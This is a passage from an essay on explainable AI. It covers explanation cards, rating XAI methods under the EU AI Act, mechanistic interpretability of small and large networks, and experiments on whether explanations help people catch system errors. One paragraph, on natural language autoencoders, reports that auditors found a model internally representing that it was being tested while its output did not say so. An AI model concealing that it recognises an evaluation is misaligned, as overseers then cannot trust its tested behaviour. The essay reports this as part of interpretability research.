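If an explanation is informative only when the recipient knows something about the model's behaviour, the provider can supply that knowledge with it. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (October 2026) proposed attaching a short card with this information to each explanation.

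In one hypothetical case, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old woman with $4,000 in her account and tells her it would have approved the loan if she had $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years. Her plan assumes that saving slightly more than the target won't hurt her chances, and that being 34 instead of 32 won't matter. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false, and she couldn't tell from the explanation.

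A card for the refused applicant in the lending example could read: "We would have approved your application if you had missed no payments. This holds as long as you earn at least 25,000 euros a year." The second sentence extends the explanation from one approved case to a range of them. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual is informative if it has such a region around it or if it also works for everyone in a region around the applicant, and is otherwise uninformative. They built a card from German credit data for an applicant without savings. Its advice was to save at least 100 marks, with warnings that this would no longer hold if the applicant opened a checking account and might not hold if they changed jobs.

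Their card for doctors plots the share SHAP assigns to a fact such as age across the 50 most similar patients, and adds a band showing how much the prediction changes when only age changes. In one of their heart-disease examples, the share for age rose with age while the patient's predicted risk fell. A wide band means the doctor should not read the plot as a forecast.

This is the best of the constructive proposals because it makes the provider responsible for finding out what an explanation supports. But the German card describes a decision tree, and a lender can read the regions directly from a tree's branches. With a neural network, the lender would have to prove that no combination of facts within the region leads to refusal. Testing thousands of combinations is easier, but it shows only that the lender found no exceptions. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards prevent misunderstandings.

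### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help companies meet Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, ask a related question: which existing methods come closest to what the Act demands? They rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, decided which properties each article requires, and combined the ratings into a score between 0 and 1. Their formula gives these results for Article 86, the right of an affected person to an explanation:

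| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also has the highest overall score for Articles 13 (information for deployers) and 14 (human oversight), and for Article 11 (technical documentation). Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't prove compliance. The ratings are judgements based on the literature. ChatGPT produced the first draft, and the researchers changed every score in it.

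This table isn't a good reason for companies to choose SHAP. SHAP's perfect mark for faithfulness depends on computing its values exactly, which is intractable for neural networks in general, and its mark for robustness is hard to reconcile with a top reason that changed in 42.9% of comparisons. The marks also measure how well a method describes one output, but someone who wants to contest a refusal needs to know what would have changed it. A counterfactual that the lender has checked by running the model shows this directly, while SHAP's shares may not show it at all.

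## Whether a neural network can be turned into readable equations

LIME and SHAP describe a model by running it and watching its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability research instead examines a network's parameters and internal activity to try to work out what the network computes. Programmers sometimes do the same with compiled software, recovering readable code from a file of numbers.

It could well work for networks too, because anyone with the parameters has the whole calculation, and each step is simple arithmetic. Researchers can record every intermediate value, switch off any unit and rerun the network as often as they like. If a short formula for the lender's network exists, this approach is one way to find it.

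### Addition on a 113-hour clock

The clearest success involved a network that did arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which leaves a remainder of 17.

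The network had roughly 227,000 parameters, about 40 times as many as the lender's. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those and failed on the rest, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it got nearly all of the unseen pairs right, which means it had learned a general method.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the weights. The network treats numbers as angles. It uses a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number, and for each one it

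1. converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb)
2. combines them using two identities from school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112 by computing cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

It then adds up the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and picks the c with the highest total.

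This works because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 70 + 60 and c = 17, a + b − c is 113, so the angle is exactly k turns. One frequency would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is 8 away from the right one and 14 × 8 is 112, one less than 113. But with k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 gets a total of 5 and 25 gets about 1.4.

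No programmer would add numbers this way, but it is a readable formula:

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum runs over the five values of k, and αₖ is the weight the network gives to each.

### How much of the network the formula explains

Nanda and colleagues gave several lines of evidence for their formula. The network's weights and activity rise and fall in regular waves as the inputs change. The final layer uses almost only sines and cosines at the five frequencies. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 mostly follow a simple expression in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

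The remaining evidence came from interventions, which are harder to explain away. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance clearly worse, while removing everything except those five made it slightly better.

The formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of a, b and c. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the test loss, a measure of error, from 0.00000024 to about 0.00000005. The formula is therefore better at addition than the network, which means that it only approximates the network's own equation. Most of the remaining 5% of the variance isn't needed for the task.

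Ignoring that 5% is harmless here because everybody knows the right answers. But if a formula explained 95% of the variance in a lender's scores, the unexplained 5% might still be why an applicant was refused a loan, and nobody would know whether it was noise or something the network had learned about people like them.

Knowing the right answers also helped the researchers recognise the method, but the analysis still took a lot of manual work. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that other operations on the same kind of clock are harder to analyse exactly, because some have no known algorithm to look for. There is no known algorithm for predicting who will repay a loan either.

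### Searching for a short formula

Symbolic regression skips the inside of the network and searches for a short formula that matches its outputs. The lender could run its network on 100,000 invented applicants and record the scores. A search program would then generate many small random formulas from the 20 facts, some constants, and operations such as addition and multiplication. It would rank them by

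error + λ × length

where λ sets the price of a longer formula. The program keeps the best ones, alters them or swaps pieces between them, and repeats this thousands of times. At the end, the lender gets a list with the most accurate formula the program found at each length.

The method has done well in physics. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data about the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. Symbolic regression then turned the force the network had learned into a formula equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation. Building Newton's second and third laws into the network helped considerably. It also mattered that the force follows a short law with only a few quantities.

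With more inputs, the search becomes unmanageable. Ten inputs chosen from 20 (with repeats) and joined by nine basic operations can form about 10^22 formulas, even without constants, though many are equivalent. Marco Virgolin and Solon Pissis proved in 2022 that finding the best formula is NP-hard. Search programs therefore rely on luck and good heuristics, and usually can't guarantee that their result is the best formula.

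A good match is also weak evidence of how the network gets its answers, or of whether the formula would match it for applicants unlike the invented ones. Rudin's objection to simplified explanations applies wherever the formula and the network disagree. If they hardly ever disagree, the lender might as well replace the network with the formula. Finding a readable model in this way may be the most practical use of symbolic regression in lending.

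### Tracing one answer through a language model

A language model has billions of parameters and no single task, so nobody expects a one-line equation to describe it. Its individual units, or neurons, have also seemed unpromising as building blocks for readable equations, because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons.

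Anthropic's circuit tracing deals with this by building a more readable substitute. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start from the fact that a transformer has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between words, and MLP layers, which resemble the lender's hidden layers, process it. The researchers

1. train a second network to reproduce the output of the MLP layers using "features", with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any given word
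2. label features by looking at the texts that activate them
3. run one prompt, keep the original model's attention patterns fixed, and add "error nodes" to make up any difference between the substitute and the original
4. draw a graph in which each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to another
5. remove the parts of the graph that had little influence on the answer
6. test what is left by suppressing features in the original model and checking that the output changes as the graph predicts.

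*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model did use the Texas features to reach its answer, although the graph also contains a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

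That is an impressive result, and a much better account of an answer than the model's own explanation. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features and still left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. On a smaller test model with 18 layers, the error was about 11.5%, and the best substitute, running on its own, chose the same next token as the original half the time. The prompts were ones where the original was right but not very confident, so easier text would have given a higher figure. Errors also build up across layers. An intervention had similar effects in the substitute and the original one layer later, but the effects differed more over further layers.

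Holding the attention patterns fixed leaves another gap. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with three options, Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945". The graph showed that Haiku answered B because features marked B as the correct option, but not how the model knew B was correct. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) have since added attention to the graphs.

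Size is the main obstacle to readable equations. A graph for a short prompt can have millions of arrows. After pruning, it often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, and it describes only one answer to one prompt.

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku does ordinary addition with several rules of thumb working side by side, rather than with a single procedure like the clock. To add 36 and 59, it uses some features that estimate the size of the answer and others that in effect store the fact that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent in two-digit addition alone.

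### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest networks. They trained the networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do it when every other unit was held at its average value.

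One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit that does this has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the network outputs the matching mark. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall performance.

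A second circuit shows how such an account can reveal failures that a network's users should know about. The circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network did so when tested, and ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

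Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and they think these networks are unlikely ever to match the best models. They took about a day to work out each of three circuits by hand. They have early results from linking a sparse network to an ordinary one, so that changes to a readable unit in the first carry over to the second.

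*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse networks can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

The extra computation would hardly matter to the lender. Even 1,000 times the computation of its present network is only about 5 million multiplications per applicant, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Sparse training might therefore suit credit scoring better than chatbots. But Gao and colleagues tested it only on code, and a sparse credit model would have to outperform the additive models that lenders can already read.

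### Whether full understanding is still a sensible aim

The teams best placed to reverse-engineer large models have mostly turned to other work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), by Nanda, Smith and six others, announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly, with measurable progress. Nanda had led the work on the addition network, so the scepticism came from within the field.

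Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on 3 December that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. Complete accounts have proven difficult, and the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is urgency, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

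The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of internal values into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the values from the description alone. More accurate rebuilding means the description contains more information about the values. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped auditors find cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

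This method is useful for investigators, but it doesn't produce readable equations. The translator is itself a large network that nobody can read, and its training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so auditors have to confirm its descriptions by other means.

Some researchers think the field gave up too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that superposition was the wrong diagnosis. Researchers could make sense of almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network. Cammarata retrained it with ordinary improvements to its design and finds 99–100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately) and that 2–4% remain unexplained.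 Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns against relying on the exact percentages.

In a companion study with firmer numbers, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. They also switched neurons off and replaced their values with ones predicted from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

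Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) also concludes that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed. The neurons they selected detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters welcomed Goodfire's results but noted that nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether those results hold for models with secret designs.

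All such results need a control. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which standard brain-scan software found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The addition formula and the bracket circuit are convincing because they led to predictions that could easily have failed, while a label that merely sounds right for a neuron is much weaker evidence.

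The optimists may well be right about neurons, which would be real progress, but understanding a whole network also depends on how its parts combine. When researchers used circuit tracing to map this, they ran into millions of arrows. Gao and colleagues allow that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and suggest trying to understand one important behaviour, such as deception, instead. This seems the better approach for large models. Full reverse-engineering still makes sense for small networks that do one job, and a lender's network is closer to those.

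### If the equations were correct but very long

Even if researchers could describe every neuron in a large model, the result might not satisfy anyone who demands an explanation. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons. At 25 words each, their descriptions would total about 41 million words, or roughly 400 books, and would still leave out the attention layers and the connections between neurons.

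A neural network written out as equations would be far too long to count as a readable model. It wouldn't help a refused applicant, who would learn more from a few runs of the model on altered data. A controller with 30 seconds to act couldn't consult it either.

Experts could do much more with readable equations. A computer could search them because their parts would have meanings, unlike a list of raw parameters. An engineer could look for conditions that cause failure, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists, and include them in the controller's training. A tester could use the equations to decide what to test. In principle, analyzing them could even rule out some failures that are too rare to catch in any practical number of trials. A union's expert could find every component that responds to sick leave and see how it affects a worker's rating.

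A partial account of a network is already useful for most of these purposes, but it can't establish that a factor plays no part in a decision. The lender's two-fact formula is complete, so an auditor can see that it doesn't include place of birth. If an account covers 95% of a network, place of birth might still play a part in the other 5%.

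## Whether explanations help people catch a system's errors

A supervisor can approve a wrong recommendation even with an accurate explanation of it. Researchers have studied how often this happens by giving some people a system's advice with an explanation and others the same advice without one.

The results are easy to misread because a supervisor can either accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject right advice. Suppose a system's yes-or-no advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a caseworker accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so 74 decisions are right. With explanations, the caseworker trusts the system more, accepting 72 of the 80 right recommendations and rejecting only 6 of the 20 wrong ones, so 78 decisions are right. The caseworker is more accurate overall but catches six of the system's errors instead of ten.

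### Showing people the weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the experiments most relevant to the demand for equations. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum, like the lender's formula for z. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its estimates. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Its estimates were practically the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from what the screen showed.

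In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then saw twelve more. Most had to guess the model's estimate, look at it and then give their own estimate, while a comparison group worked without a model. People who saw the weights of a model that used only two facts about each apartment were the best at guessing its output, so they had understood it. But they followed its estimates no more closely than people who used an eight-fact model with its workings hidden. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

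The researchers invented the last apartment to make the model fail. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the estimate. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who couldn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's estimate. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

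In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model. This let the researchers calculate the "weight of advice":

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model's estimate of $1 million and settles on $900,000 has moved halfway toward the estimate, which counts as a weight of 0.5. On average, people moved about as far toward the estimates of the two-fact model with visible weights as toward those of the eight-fact black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights were neither better nor worse at correcting its mistakes.

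The fourth experiment tested whether the harm came from the extra numbers distracting people from the apartment itself. About half of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again did worse. With it, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

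The participants were laypeople with little at stake, and the experiments used one kind of model for one task, so a professional valuer might have used the weights better. The researchers themselves did, because they could see from the weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and so they knew which apartment to invent. The formula helped the researchers find the failure in advance, even though it didn't help participants notice it while they were making decisions.

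### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals have also failed to catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants at hospitals in 13 American states. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the design and results. The participants read about real patients with respiratory failure, looked at chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Half of them got heat maps along with the model's ratings.

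Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also used models they had deliberately trained to be biased, including one that rated patients as likely to have pneumonia if they were 80 or older. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, to about 62%.

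The heat maps did not help clinicians recover from the drop in accuracy, although they should have exposed the bias. They highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, when the evidence for pneumonia would be in the lungs. Sarah Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heat map means as well as what is in the picture. Some may have taken the coloured areas as a sign that the model had examined the X-ray carefully.

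The clinicians worked from written cases, so the experiment can't show how often they would have caught the error with real patients. They also saw only a few predictions each, which left little time to discover that a model was biased. But many supervisors encounter a new system in similar circumstances, and the FDA hopes clinicians can independently review a recommendation, which requires them to notice problems like this one.

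Another experiment found little extra benefit from heat maps even when the AI was not deliberately biased. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Because everyone followed this order, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the same scan again.

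A study can also report better accuracy without testing whether people catch the system's errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, so a clinician who accepted all the advice without checking it would have got a perfect score.

### The average effect

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of classification tasks. Among 7,706 people who got AI advice, those who also got an explanation were more accurate by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That is about one percentage point if people's accuracy typically varies by 12 points around the average. By the same conversion, AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by about six points (0.52 standard deviations) compared with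 no help, so most of the benefit came from the advice.

The true effect may be even smaller than one point. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The participants were making decisions, not contesting them, so the counterfactual result isn't evidence against sending counterfactuals to refused applicants.

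Haag's results concern overall accuracy, so they don't show how much of the small gain came from people catching the system's errors. People could even be catching fewer errors, as in the caseworker example.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 74 studies, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether people working with AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. According to a summary by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the combination did worse on average than the better of the two. It tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Explanations did not change this.

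### Trust and better decisions

An explanation can make people trust a system without making their decisions more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, cites earlier work in which participants accepted advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate.

A 2026 experiment by Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, suggests how this happens. They had 200 people classify prices online with an AI's help, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They counted how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and how often they gave up a wrong answer for right advice.

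The explanations made the system seem more transparent, and this perception was directly linked to people being misled less often. But people who found the system more transparent also thought it more competent and attributed more responsibility to it, and both beliefs were linked to being misled more often. There were no comparable effects when the advice was right. The researchers assigned only the explanations at random, so they can't be sure that these beliefs caused the mistakes.

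If explanations do make people feel less responsible for decisions, that complicates the argument that supervisors need explanations because they are responsible for the outcome. A pilot or caseworker who receives an explanation could feel less responsible for a decision while remaining just as responsible in law.

People's satisfaction with an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it helps them catch errors. The medical imaging review describes an experiment in which 118 people without medical expertise rated counterfactual images above two kinds of heat map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. In Haag's analysis, however, counterfactuals did not improve accuracy. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people over-relied on AI less when they were made to think first, for example by deciding before they saw the AI's answer. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs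 that reduced over-reliance most. An employer that asks its staff which display they prefer may therefore choose one that makes errors harder to catch.

### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Explanations do help when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with five experiments in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer without them. Offering more money for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

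Vasconcelos and colleagues concluded that people weigh the effort of checking against the effort of doing the task themselves and the temptation to accept the advice. If a route through a maze is drawn on the screen, people can see in seconds whether it runs into a wall. A doctor can check a recommended dose almost as quickly if it follows from a published guideline. A list of SHAP shares is harder to use for checking. A caseworker who reads that income contributed −0.6 to a score has nothing to compare the number with, and the number could be accurate even if the decision is wrong.

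An explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier experiments with this in mind. When people tried to detect deceptive texts, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. When they judged whether a text was positive or negative, explanations helped little, because they added hardly any useful information beyond what people could work out themselves. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they miss.

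Suppose a lender followed that advice. Its caseworkers can already see that an applicant missed two payments, so an explanation that these lowered the score adds little. A note that both payments belong to someone with a different date of birth would be far more useful, and the caseworkers could check it in the file.

### Explanations for air traffic controllers

The pilots' and controllers' organisations want explanations mainly for safety, but most experiments with controllers have measured workload and acceptance. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, tested 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training in Toulouse. A search algorithm proposed new routes to keep aircraft apart. A "black box" display showed only the proposal and the instructions to give. A second display added a heat map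 with green areas, where a changed route would be safe, and red areas, where it would bring two aircraft within seven nautical miles of each other.

This kind of heat map is more useful for checking a proposal than a heat map on an X-ray, because it shows what would happen if the controller chose a different route. Brain recordings indicated a lower workload with the heat map, and participants were more willing to use it. But they didn't expect it to improve their speed or accuracy more than the black box would. In interviews, the experts favoured the black box and worried that the heat map could clutter the screen and hide critical information.

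Both positive results only just reached statistical significance, and the study had 21 participants and one measured scenario for each display. The researchers didn't report whether controllers made better decisions or rejected bad proposals, so the study can't show that heat maps make air traffic safer.

The European research projects have similar gaps, judging by the review in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025). ARTIMATION compared a black box, a heat map and a "story board" with a timeline and an alternative solution, and air traffic controllers preferred the black box. In a second test, it used SHAP, LIME and DALEX to explain predicted take-off delays. Controllers liked DALEX best but complained that none of the methods made clear why the factors mattered for their work. TAPAS built prototypes for managing traffic flow and resolving conflicts,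 assessed them against a usability checklist, and produced advice on when and how to give explanations so that users would accept and trust the system.

A third project, MAHALO, varied the amount of explanation and how closely the advice conformed to the controller's habits. It measured acceptance, agreement and workload, among other things. Conformance affected the results, but the amount of explanation didn't. This should concern designers, because advice can match a controller's habits and still be wrong.

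Fennedy and colleagues asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want an explanation. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed a solution. All eight wanted explanations for writing reports and seven for talking to a supervisor, but they tended to rank these two purposes as the least important. Half wanted an explanation if they disagreed with the advice. If they agreed, seven said they didn't need one, and the eighth wanted it only on request.

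Controllers would save time by skipping the explanation when they agree with the advice, but they would miss errors they share with the system. A controller who has overlooked the same aircraft as the system will agree with its advice and never ask why. An automatic warning about unusual traffic, like the message about bathrooms, might help then. The interviews show what eight controllers think they would want from an imaginary system. Finding out what helps them would require an experiment with deliberately wrong advice.

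### Learning before the decision

Most of these experiments gave participants little chance to learn when a system fails. In the 74 studies that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without finding out whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues separated the results by whether participants got this feedback. They measured how far the people and the AI together did better or worse than whichever was better alone, in standard deviations:

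| AI advice with explanations | Number of results | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback plausibly matters because people can learn what an explanation looks like when the advice is wrong only if somebody tells them it was wrong. But the interval for results with feedback includes zero, and none of the 74 studies assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. In experiments with about 1,500 people, published in 2024, Daehwan Ahn and colleagues varied both feedback and interpretability and found that both had only modest effects on performance.

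Feedback also has to cover the kinds of cases the system gets wrong. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, participants learned the true prices of ten ordinary practice apartments. They saw that the model was usually close, but had no practice with apartments as unusual as the one they saw later, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms.

Training can include such cases. All eight of Fennedy and colleagues' controllers said explanations had been very important when they were learning the job. Instructors paused the simulator when a situation became too complex, pointed at the radar screen and went over recordings afterwards. For live traffic, the controllers suggested short messages or a "Why?" button and preferred to keep the details for later. Participants in the Toulouse study likewise thought the heat map more valuable for training and planning than for real-time work.

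Such training may work best if it focuses on a system's weaknesses. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tobias Rieger and others, which found that explaining an AI's weaknesses improved performance in a dynamic control task. Engineers who know a model fails on a certain kind of traffic could put that traffic into a simulator, let trainees accept the bad advice, and then show them the result. Trainees would still be unprepared for failures the engineers hadn't found.

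A simulator can show an air traffic controller within minutes that two aircraft would have come too close. A loan officer can get feedback that quickly only from old cases. Those cases don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, so loan officers can't use them to practise spotting wrongful refusals.
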